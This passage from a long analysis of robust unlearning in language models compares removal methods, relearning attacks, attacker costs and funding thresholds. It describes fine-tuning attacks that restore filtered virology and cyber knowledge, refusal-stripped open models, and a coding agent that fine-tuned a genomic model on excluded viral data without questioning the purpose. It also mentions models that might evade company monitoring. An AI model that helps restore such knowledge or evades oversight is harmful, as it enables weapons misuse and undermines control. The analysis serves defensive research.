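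Their main comparison used models with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module is active and always learns from it, while the shared weights learn from it only half the time, at random. On a fifth of the general batches, a randomly chosen module is also active, so that the shared weights learn to work with or without it.

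GRAM with a module deleted came close to a model trained on filtered text, both before and after a relearning attack. MaxEnt seemed effective before the attack, but fine-tuning reversed most of its effect. GRAM also needed one training run to produce all five versions of the model (one with no sensitive subject and one for each of the four), while filtering needed five.

Another method in the comparison, FT-LoRA, did about as well as GRAM. It trains a shared model on filtered text and then adds a small set of extra weights for each subject. Without the extra weights, the shared model is a never-trained model, so its resistance is not evidence that knowledge can be removed. GRAM's result is more informative because its shared weights did learn from some of the virology batches.

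Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size, and both seemed to become harder to attack as they grew.

Part of that trend comes from the design of the attack, which used 512 passages, or about 0.5 million tokens, per subject for every model size. The training data grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per weight, and the sensitive subjects together always amounted to 1% of the general text. If the four subjects had equal shares, the attacker had about 20% as much text on a subject as the smallest model had lost, but only about 0.2% as much as the largest had lost. Roland and colleagues say that the fixed amount of text makes the trend unsurprising, and they expect partial recovery with substantially more text, even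 from filtered models.

The experiment does not measure recovery cost, because no model had to reach a fixed target. It compares GRAM with a never-trained model at one small budget. This is still a useful test for hidden knowledge, which tends to return early, as it did with MaxEnt at the same budget. But it does not show whether the two models would remain similar over the tens of millions of tokens that Shilov and colleagues used. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they do not know how later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

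GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. Roland and colleagues express knowledge of a subject as the fraction of ordinary training that would produce it, so a lower score means more was removed. Before any attack, GRAM's models scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA. A score of 0.60 still leaves a good deal of knowledge in place.

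### Moving the weights of a finished model

The methods that come closest to a never-trained model either begin before pretraining or need nearly as much compute as repeating it. A developer with a finished model would prefer a method that needs less compute, and several groups have reported methods that start from such a model and better resist recovery.

The weight-space methods of Siddiqui and colleagues follow from their observation that unlearned models are easy to restore when their weights have barely moved. One of the methods, Weight Distortion, adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on the retain set. This resembles the last two steps of UNDO, with the original training labels in place of a teacher. Another adds a reward for distance to the usual loss, so that training minimises

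$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\lambda$ sets how much distance counts.

The attacker fine-tuned the model on the retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the 500 forgotten pictures, and the researchers then tested it on forgotten pictures not used in the attack. They included a model retrained without any of the 500. Both methods resisted much better than earlier ones such as circuit breaking. Adding TAR to other unlearning methods did not increase resistance.

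The procedure lowered accuracy on new pictures and required a lot of compute, even for these small image classifiers. Unlearning took 100 passes through the data, compared with 300 for the original training. For language models, the closest evidence that moving the weights helps comes from UNDO, which has the same two drawbacks.

### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning creates a single mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten facts. Fine-tuning on a few of those facts would then disable the mechanism and release the rest. They therefore build several such mechanisms, so that disabling one leaves others working.

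To do this, they divide the forget set at random into groups, such as A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. Because the model must still know B and C after the first stage, that stage has to create a mechanism that suppresses only A. If an attacker later relearns C, that mechanism should stay in place.

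The researchers tested this on Zephyr-7B by fine-tuning on some groups and measuring accuracy on the rest, much as in the held-out facts test. They used two kinds of attack, one with multiple-choice questions and one with ordinary text on the subject. These are the WMDP results for RMU:

| | Relearn C, test A: questions | Relearn C, test A: text | Relearn A, test C: questions | Relearn A, test C: text |
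|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43% | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| Layered RMU | 26% | 36% | 50% | 54% |

The protection works in one direction. An attacker who has only group C recovers almost nothing about A from questions, but one who has group A recovers more about C than they would without the layers. Ordinary text is a stronger attack than questions and undoes over half of the gain in the first column. With a second unlearning method, SimNPO, the protection from layering was weaker but more even in both directions.

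A real attacker is unlikely to be limited to group C. The groups are random samples of the same subject, so anyone who collects virology papers will probably have material from every group, including group A. Qian and colleagues also report that the method is sensitive to its settings and hard to extend to many groups, because the model has to distinguish each group from all the others. They had no never-trained language model for comparison. Their results support the idea that a shared mechanism causes much of the rapid recovery, but they don't show how much less text an attacker would need.

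### Aiming at the minor components

The strongest scores on the held-out facts test come from Xiao and colleagues, who steer unlearning away from the directions in which a model's activations vary most. Before calculating the unlearning loss, they remove those directions from each activation $h$:

$$P_{\perp}(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k.$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average activation, $v_1$ to $v_{K-1}$ are the directions with the greatest variation, and $\langle h, v_k\rangle$ measures how far $h$ extends along each one. Unlearning then acts on the remaining minor components. Eight directions were removed for biology and 32 for cybersecurity.

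Their best results come from combining this with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking, like circuit breaking, pushes the outputs of the hidden units towards a right angle with their original values. CIR removes the shared directions from each weight update instead of from the loss. The table shows how much each part affects Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the held-out questions after the attack.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
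|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking alone | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| With minor components | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| With CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| With both | 31.6% | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Targeting the minor components does little by itself but adds 3 to 6 percentage points when combined with CIR. Xiao and colleagues checked that the choice of directions matters. When they removed 32 random directions in the cybersecurity experiment, accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. They also report smaller recoveries on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

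The experiments also did not include a never-trained model, but such a model would score close to chance under this particular attack, however long the fine-tuning lasted. A score of 26.4% on biology is consistent with that.

The recovery ratio depends on a different attack, in which the attacker has papers that do contain the answers. If unlearning left most of the surrounding knowledge in place, a treated model might pass the held-out facts test and still learn from those papers much faster than a never-trained model. Xiao and colleagues did not run that attack, so the ratio for the most promising post-training method is unknown.

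## What recovery costs a real attacker

A funder cannot tell from a token count whether an attacker could afford the attack. The attacker pays for computing time, for text to train on and for skilled work, and also runs some risk of getting caught. If the attack takes $n$ training runs at a price of $c$ each, the bill is roughly

$$\text{bill} = n\,c + d + w + r,$$

where $d$ is the cost of the text, $w$ is the cost of labour, and $r$ is the chance of detection multiplied by what detection would cost the attacker. Nobody has measured all of these for a single attack. Computing time is the easiest to price.

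### Computing time

The 305-million-token attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed an H200 at 5.97 dollars an hour in *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, before an update due in October 2026. At that rate, the attack costs about 203 dollars. According to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the market rate was 6.88 dollars on 28 November, up 14.7% in a week, which brings the attack to about 234 dollars. AWS rents these processors in blocks of eight, so using only two for 17 hours would cost a customer about 812 dollars.

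The table applies the November rate to other amounts of training on the same model, assuming the price is proportional to the number of tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Price of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing circuit breaking (under 1,000 steps) | under 33 million | under 25 dollars |
| The full attack | 305 million | 234 dollars |
| Forty full attacks with different settings | 12 billion | 9,400 dollars |
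| Repeating the whole of pretraining | 550 billion | 420,000 dollars |

The 234-dollar attack ended without restoring the filtered models. But even an attack a hundred times as long would cost only about 23,000 dollars in computing.

A larger model costs more to train on each token. The same attack on a model with 70 billion weights would cost about 2,400 dollars. Pretraining costs rise much faster with model size, because developers also train larger models on more text. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. At the same price per operation, that would cost about 90 million dollars. A large company probably pays much less, but an attacker who starts from the released weights avoids nearly all of the pretraining cost.

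Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered this kind of attacker when they tested gpt-oss for OpenAI in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed someone with technical expertise and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. One million dollars would pay for more than 4,000 runs of the $234 attack, so this attacker could still afford the computing if a defence only multiplied the number of training steps by a thousand.

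A large difference in recovery ratio can amount to very little money. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a strictly filtered model needed seven times as much text as the RMU model. Their models had only 254 million weights, so the computing would have cost roughly 5 dollars for the filtered model and 75 cents for the RMU model. The filtered model also needed 79 million more tokens of biology text, and whether that matters depends on how hard the text is to find.

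### Finding the text

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that attackers will be limited more by good training text than by computing. They note that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to build, and infer that an attacker's text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. At $50,000, the text would cost more than 200 times as much as the computing for their attack.

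The WMDP figure is at best a rough guide to an attacker's cost. It includes writing thousands of exam questions for the evaluations, which an attacker doesn't need, and the biology forget set consists of existing research papers. But O'Brien and colleagues expect that the expertise to assemble genuinely dangerous material would be substantially harder to obtain.

They also admit that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects how well fine-tuning on it works. If a rough collection put together in an afternoon worked almost as well as one that experts had spent months selecting, the text would cost very little, and filtering would offer much less protection than the 200,000-dollar figure suggests. If only the expert selection worked, the text could account for most of the cost. Their attack doesn't show which case is true because it used a single collection, which included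 the papers behind the test questions.

Training data can cost far more than computing. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about 1 million dollars to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as 50,000 dollars on 2026 hardware. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, which took decades of laboratory work and about 12 billion dollars to build.

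But that is what it cost to produce the data. The Protein Data Bank is public, so the next person to train on it pays almost nothing for it. Similarly, someone who wants to teach a model virology only has to find, select and clean the published results, not repeat the experiments. Text stays expensive only when the important facts are unpublished or their owners control access to them. For this reason, Righetti and colleagues want policymakers to secure the most concerning new datasets on viruses, and they point to a proposal that would require researchers to prove their identity and get approval before using them.

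Data filtering also creates a dataset useful to an attacker, since the rejected documents are already sorted by subject. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld those documents as a precaution. A developer who filters has to guard the rejected text or delete it, because a leak would save an attacker most of the work of collecting it.

Shilov and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, so an attacker may also need less text as models improve.

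### Skill and labour

Fine-tuning used to require someone who could write the training code, prepare the data and diagnose failed runs. AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, can now do much of this work.

Righetti and colleagues tested how much an agent helps. In March 2026, Lukosiute spent a weekend using the agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers had deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data. Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology. The agent assembled a dataset from public sources, adapted existing training code, and ran and monitored the training. The attempt cost about 760 dollars, and the agent never refused or asked what the work was for.

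They measured the result by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. Guessing randomly among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. On the viral sequences used in training, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On similar sequences the model had not seen, it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, but that set was small and the drop could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$). The loss was still falling when they stopped training, so a longer run might have produced a clearer result.

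Black, a specialist, had earlier taken several weeks to do similar work without an agent. That comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, because Lukosiute could use training code for Evo 2 that other researchers published after Black's work. The comparison also had no control group. Righetti and colleagues think the misuse risk from the fine-tuned model is low, since other public models already perform better on some of the relevant tasks.

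This is still decent evidence that an agent can supply the knowledge of biology and do much of the programming, but weaker evidence that someone with no technical background could succeed with one. Lukosiute had to choose the hardware and steer the agent between sessions. When the work had to restart because a disk was too small, the agent didn't repeat a correction to the data, and Lukosiute missed the mistake. Righetti and colleagues see an engineer working with an agent as a preview of what agents may soon do alone.

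The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI systems may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out or removed. The brief does not estimate how much labour this would save.

Agents may reduce the cost of collecting text as well as the cost of labour. Righetti and colleagues expect them to help gather information now scattered across the appendices of scientific articles. If so, a defence that relies on the text being tedious to collect will weaken as agents improve, even if nobody publishes anything new.

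An ambitious attack still requires more skill. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and combined public biology datasets with internal ones. They say a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this material.

### Failed attempts and detection

Failed attempts at a relearning attack add to the cost of computing and labour but hardly to the risk of detection, because the attacker can fine-tune the model at home. Failed attacks on live computer systems are more likely to be noticed. Wallace and colleagues estimate that their fine-tuned gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They think this might be acceptable to a well-funded attacker working on a private copy of some software, but would probably deter one who had to stay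 hidden on somebody else's network.

The UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that nobody monitors private copies of a released model. An attacker may still attract attention by stealing weights, applying for restricted data, recruiting a specialist or using a coding agent on a company's servers. Righetti and colleagues recommend that the company look for suspicious fine-tuning, but in their own test the agent's safeguards did not interfere.

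They also recommend that DNA synthesis companies screen customers' orders. This could stop someone from turning a model's advice into a pathogen, but it wouldn't make the model any harder to restore. The risk of detection, $r$, is therefore probably small for an attacker who downloads a public model, but would be much larger for one who had to steal the weights first.

### Paying the bill once

Once one attacker has restored a model, anyone who receives a copy of the file has the knowledge without collecting text or training anything. If the restoration cost 50,000 dollars and 1,000 people used the result, that would be 50 dollars per person.

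The attacker could also share the training text, which others could reuse on the next model and on models from other developers. Restored weights are useful only while people want to use that particular model. For a filtered model, finding the text may be the largest expense, so after a leak the next attacker would need only a few hundred dollars of computing and perhaps a weekend of work. Sharing the right training settings would save less, mainly the cost of failed runs.

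People already share open models with their refusals removed. Wallace and colleagues made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its other abilities.

Restored knowledge may not spread in the same way. Many people want a model that doesn't refuse, often for harmless reasons, while a group planning an attack has good reason to keep its model secret. But someone could also restore the knowledge without intending harm. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for general scientific skill could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. A laboratory might teach a filtered model virology for its own research and then publish the weights, as researchers often do, and an attacker could then download the model for free.

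A typical attacker's budget is the wrong benchmark for the recovery cost, because better-funded groups might recover the knowledge and publish the result. Spending 50,000 dollars may be too much for a lone amateur, but it is modest for a company or a university.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker who has the right text may not need to train on it, since even a filtered model can use text in its prompt.

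To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the WMDP forget set and had another model write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard before reading the abstract but trivial afterward. The closed-book version gave the tested model only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

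The filtered models scored well on the open-book version of the test, where the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking was a better defense here because it disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the answer.

But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking. This is a serious weakness because the prompt supplies the facts, so fine-tuning only has to stop the model from mishandling the text. That takes much less training than teaching it the subject.

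An attacker who has collected the text for a relearning attack can use it more cheaply by putting passages from it in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The attack's roughly 150 million tokens of distinct text are far too many for one prompt, but a search program can pick out the few relevant passages for each question.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the tool directly, and the model adds little. The relevant measure for safety is how much better a person does with the model and the source than with the source alone. By that measure, the open-book test is not very alarming, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had read the abstract.

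The reply is convincing for a single fact stated in one abstract, but less so when the answer depends on twenty papers, some of which contradict each other, and the reader doesn't know the terminology. A model with a general understanding of biology could explain the papers and work out which results apply. The open-book test didn't measure this ability, because each question needed only one abstract.

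OpenAI's tests suggest that search can make a capable model considerably more useful in biology. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, and attribute most of its improvement on biology tests to browsing and the removal of refusals. In cybersecurity, browsing hardly helped. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts at hacking challenges, and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most of its failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early, which more browsing wouldn't fix. None of these tests compared a person using the model with the same person using only the search engine, so they don't show how much the model adds.

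Knowledge removal therefore protects best against requests for information that is hard to find or understand. An attacker doesn't need the model for information that is easy to find and understand. If the information is easy to find but hard to understand, a filtered model can still help when the attacker gives it the text.

### Other models as substitutes

An attacker can also use a different model. Restoring the treated model makes sense only if it is cheaper than every other way of getting the same help, so the obstacle an attacker really faces is

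$$\text{effective cost} = \min(\text{cost of restoring the model},\ \text{cost of the cheapest alternative}).$$

If another model with the same knowledge is free to download, the second cost is close to zero, however well the first developer removed the knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss is the most detailed attempt to make this comparison before a release. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and compared it with three open models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 trained not to refuse.

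The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On written questions about biological threats, its lead over all three other open models was within the margin of error. It clearly beat them only on a new set of troubleshooting questions, where the version without the extra training clearly beat them too. In four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. OpenAI concludes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that on most biology evaluations another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's score.

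OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. But Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison, since an attacker could probably get more out of those models than their scores suggest. A more serious limitation is that they may not have found the strongest version of gpt-oss, because they had little expert training data, used simple tools, and did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

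For that reason, the study does not test how much the filter protected gpt-oss. OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To check the effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. The two models' biology scores were about the same. Removing half of the text on a subject evidently leaves enough to learn it from, which fits the earlier evidence that filtering has to be thorough.

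Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of comparing each new model only with existing ones. If every release is slightly more dangerous than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk, while the total risk keeps rising. They recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well.

Open models have also improved since then. On Epoch AI's general capability index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.6. These scores don't measure hazardous biology, but an attacker who wants a capable model now has better options than restoring gpt-oss.

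Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index had averaged 4 months since January. In cybersecurity, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October. *How far behind are open models?* reports 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure may be more reliable, since developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. AISI cautions against applying its cybersecurity results to other subjects, and none of these estimates is specific to biology.

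Open models are also cheap to run and rarely refuse. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a company network, using 100 million tokens per attempt. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.6, 46 dollars with the open model GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that even the most cautious open model refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts, while the most cautious closed model refused almost all of them.

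Suppose a developer removed hazardous knowledge from one of the best closed models and a thief then stole the weights. If open models kept that knowledge and continued to improve at the current pace, the thief could download an equally capable one within four to ten months. If the treated model were itself open, the wait could be much shorter, because a rival may already have a comparable model available on the day of release. Removal would protect for longer if the developers of all the leading open models adopted it, or if the treated model had an ability the others lacked. Otherwise, even a very high recovery cost would delay an attacker only until the next suitable model appeared.

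## Choosing the threshold that should decide investment

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research, including robust unlearning. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about 40 million dollars in five months, mostly in grants of 50,000 to 5 million dollars. It starred eight areas as its favourites and warned that it would have a high bar for three others. Robust unlearning was among the remaining ten.

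The missing star is only weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy thought of the field. It said the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew well and was not an objective ranking. One of the starred areas, practical uses of techniques for examining a model's internals, also included robust unlearning as a possible application.

### The 2025 criterion

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), the guide for applicants, suggests two uses for knowledge removal. A developer could remove a model's knowledge of virology so that fewer people could build biological weapons, or remove what the model knows about how AI companies monitor their systems, in case it tries to evade that monitoring. The guide adds that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information.

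To be eligible, applicants had to judge an unlearning method by whether an attacker with full access to the weights, but without the removed information, could still recover it from the model. Open Philanthropy thought the held-out facts test was the cleanest way to apply this standard, with the attacker free to restore the held-out facts "by any means necessary". It preferred this to easier tests because it separates unlearning from ordinary safety training and suits the case where someone steals the weights.

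This rule specifies how to evaluate a method, and a project could qualify even if its researchers don't expect it to succeed. The rule also sets no pass mark, so a funder who wanted to use it to decide whether to renew a grant would have to choose one. In Xiao and colleagues' best results, accuracy after retraining was close to guessing on biology, which looks like a pass, but a few points higher on cybersecurity, which could count as a pass or a fail.

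Open Philanthropy suggested three projects. The first was to run the test on existing methods it hadn't yet been used on, including the method behind TAR. The second was to unlearn facts that a model had inferred from other documents rather than read. The third was to develop a method that does well on the test and is based on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

At least two grants followed in May 2025. Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) records $584,108 over two years for work led by Virginia Smith and Steven Wu. Good Ventures' *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* (2025) records $484,000 over two years for Sijia Liu, Shiyu Chang and Mingyi Hong, who work at three universities. OptimAI Lab (2025) describes the second project as developing theory and algorithms for unlearning in language models.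 The grants total about $1.07 million, or 2.7% of what Open Philanthropy had expected to spend. Neither announcement includes a target for recovery cost.

### Other calls for proposals

The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists pay for, had already asked for similar work. Its *RFP* (2024) sought ways to remove hazardous biological knowledge so that the removal would withstand both adversarial prompts and fine-tuning, and offered up to 600,000 dollars for projects of a year or less. Unlike Open Philanthropy, the fund did not limit attackers to people who lack the removed information. It also did not specify how much fine-tuning a model had to withstand, and no method could pass a test without such a limit.

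The AI Safety Fund chose 11 projects from more than 100 proposals in several fields and gave them over 5 million dollars in total. None of the project titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions unlearning or tamper resistance, but titles reveal little about a project's content, and the Forum did not say how many applicants had proposed such work. According to the Forum's page on the *AI Safety Fund*, which dates the announcement to 11 December 2025, the remaining money is reserved for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

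Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team expected to give away more than $100 million in 2026. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026), which closed in May, proposes studying how quickly open-weight models are catching up in abilities relevant to biological weapons. It also proposes studying whether particular biological datasets are real bottlenecks, or whether better models and more computing could make up for their absence. Unlearning is not among its examples, but the first project would help estimate the cost of an attacker's cheapest alternative, and the second would help show whether data can keep recovery expensive.

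This call came from a different team, so it does not show that the technical safety team has lost interest in unlearning. The technical safety team may issue another call of its own. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists drafting part of a future call among the tasks for people who join the team.

### Five possible thresholds

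A funder could require that held-out facts do not return, that recovery costs more than a fixed sum, or that the treated model is as hard to teach as one never trained on the removed knowledge. It could also compare the recovery cost with the cost of learning from scratch or of the attacker's cheapest alternative.

Whichever threshold a funder chooses, the model must do badly on the hazardous subject before the attack and still be useful afterwards. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* found that accuracy hardly rose after an attack on models that unlearning had barely changed, since they had lost almost nothing. Models that unlearning had ruined did not recover much either. If a funder looked only at how much accuracy returned, both kinds would seem robust.

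The held-out facts threshold is best for finding out whether a method removes information at all. The test is cheap, and its result does not depend on the price of computing or on what other developers release. The test also matches the case of a thief who has no good source on the subject. But passing it does not show how hard recovery would be for an attacker who has a collection of virology papers.

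A fixed threshold of, say, 100,000 dollars is easy to compare with what attackers can spend. Wallace and colleagues, for example, assumed a computing budget of perhaps seven figures. But the recovery cost can fall without any change to the model, for instance when a better coding agent reduces the labour. Computing alone is also unlikely to cost that much. Casper and colleagues warn that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they are unsure whether training data is a serious obstacle. A funder who chose 100,000 dollars would mostly be assuming that the training data is expensive.

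**Parity with a never-trained model**, a recovery ratio of 1, means that a method has done everything that removing knowledge can do, so it is the best threshold for comparing methods. But parity can be cheap to overcome. Shilov and colleagues' selective gradient masking matched strict filtering, yet teaching biology to either model would have cost about 5 dollars in computing.

A method that falls short of parity can also protect better than one that reaches it. Suppose it costs 300 dollars to teach one subject to a never-trained model and 500,000 dollars to teach another. A method with a ratio of 1 on the first subject makes the attacker pay 300 dollars, while a method with a ratio of only 0.1 on the second makes the attacker pay 50,000 dollars. A funder who insisted on parity would choose the first method, even though the second costs the attacker over 160 times as much.

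**Parity with learning from scratch.** In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) sought to make harmful fine-tuning so difficult that an adversary "would rather start from scratch". They distinguished between requiring the attacker to collect more data and slowing down training. In a small experiment, they trained a language model to resist fine-tuning for identifying people's gender while keeping its ability to learn to classify their professions.

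One possible threshold is the cost of training a model from scratch, which is a realistic option for someone who needs a small classifier. If recovering the removed knowledge from a large language model cost that much, publishing the model would give an attacker no advantage, which would be a very strong argument for releasing the weights. But an attacker who starts from a useful model always inherits its general ability. The threshold is also higher than most defenders need. Repeating the pretraining of O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost about $420,000, but a recovery cost of $60,000 would be enough to stop an attacker who has $50,000.

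A funder could instead compare recovery with learning only the hazardous subject from scratch, and require the attack to need as much text on that subject as the original pretraining used. This threshold is still too strict, because a model that had never been taught the subject would fail the test. Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model needed only 67% of the original biology text.

One possible threshold is a recovery cost above that of the attacker's cheapest alternative. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released gpt-oss. According to its model card, OpenAI first asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the model did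 not reach High, and OpenAI thought a significant advance unlikely.

Setting the threshold at the cost of the attacker's alternative reflects the choice an attacker has, and it shows when further resistance would be wasted. Henderson and colleagues had similarly argued that restricting access to a model achieves little if an equally capable one is available elsewhere. But when the alternative costs almost nothing, nearly any treated model passes. A method that had failed could also pass because a rival released a more dangerous model, although nobody would be safer.

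### A simple model of who can afford the attack

None of these thresholds combines the three amounts that matter, which are the recovery cost $C$, the cost of the cheapest alternative $A$, and the attacker's budget $B$. The simple model below does. It does not come from any of the works cited, and its numbers are invented. Knowledge removal stops an attacker only if

$$\min(C, A) > B.$$

Suppose a new method raises the recovery cost from $100 to $30,000. One attacker has $1,000 and another has $50,000. Before the method is applied, both can afford to restore the knowledge. The table shows what happens afterwards, with all amounts in dollars.

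| Cheapest alternative | Lowest cost before | Lowest cost after | Attacker with 1,000 | Attacker with 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 500 | Gets help | Gets help |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | Stopped | Gets help |
| 100,000 | 100 | 30,000 | Stopped | Gets help |

The method makes recovery 300 times as expensive, but it stops neither attacker when the alternative costs 500 dollars. In the other two cases it stops only the poorer attacker. A recovery cost of 1,001 dollars would have done the same, so the increase beyond that makes no difference to either attacker.

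In the row where the alternative costs 10,000 dollars, no increase in recovery cost will stop the richer attacker, and the funder would do better to look for ways to make the alternative harder to use. In the row where it costs 100,000 dollars, raising the recovery cost from 30,000 to just over 50,000 dollars would stop this attacker, which the 300-fold increase did not do, even though this increase is less than twofold.

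A funder can first choose the largest attacker budget it wants to defend against, then check whether the attacker's cheapest alternative to recovering the knowledge from the model costs more than that. If it does, the funder can set the same budget as the minimum recovery cost. If the alternative costs less, no recovery cost is high enough to justify the research as a defence against that attacker.

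The model does not account for sharing between attackers. In the last row, if the attacker with 50,000 dollars publishes the restored language model, the attacker with 1,000 dollars can use it too. Where this is likely, $B$ should be the budget of the richest group that might publish a restored model.

The model also treats $C$ as known, although somebody may find a cheaper attack later. A funder should therefore ask how likely $C$ is to stay above $B$ for as long as the protection needs to last.

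### Comparing a grant with other uses of the money

Passing the threshold would make a method useful, but a funder also has to consider how likely that is and what else the money could do. Let $K$ be the size of the grant. Let $V$ be the value of success, measured as the amount the funder would otherwise have to spend on its next-best project to reduce risk by as much. The grant is worth making if

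$$p_{\text{works}} \times p_{\text{adopted}} \times p_{\text{alternative}} \times V > K.$$

The first is the probability that the research produces a method with a high enough recovery cost. The second is the probability that developers use the method, given that it works. The third is the probability that the cheapest alternative then stays out of attackers' reach long enough to matter.

Suppose the grant is 600,000 dollars, a little more than Carnegie Mellon received, and success would be worth 8 million dollars. If the three probabilities are 20%, 50% and 50%, the chance of a useful result is 5% and the expected value is 400,000 dollars, which is less than the grant, so the funder should spend the money elsewhere. If the research were equally promising but the last probability were 90%, the expected value would be 720,000 dollars and the grant would be worth making.

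Investigating the alternative first makes sense because it requires no new unlearning method. Wallace and colleagues' tests of rival open models are an example of how to start.

A funder can also run a cheap test of the method before making a large grant. Suppose an outside team would charge 20,000 dollars to attack an early version. That price is plausible because forty attacks the size of those O'Brien and colleagues ran would need about 9,400 dollars of computing. Suppose also that the early version would pass this test 90% of the time if the research was going to succeed, and 20% of the time if it was going to fail. With the original probabilities, a working method is worth 2 million dollars on average, after allowing for adoption and the alternative.

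| Decision | Expected gain or loss, in dollars |
|---|---|
| Refuse the grant | 0 |
| Make the grant at once | −200,000 |
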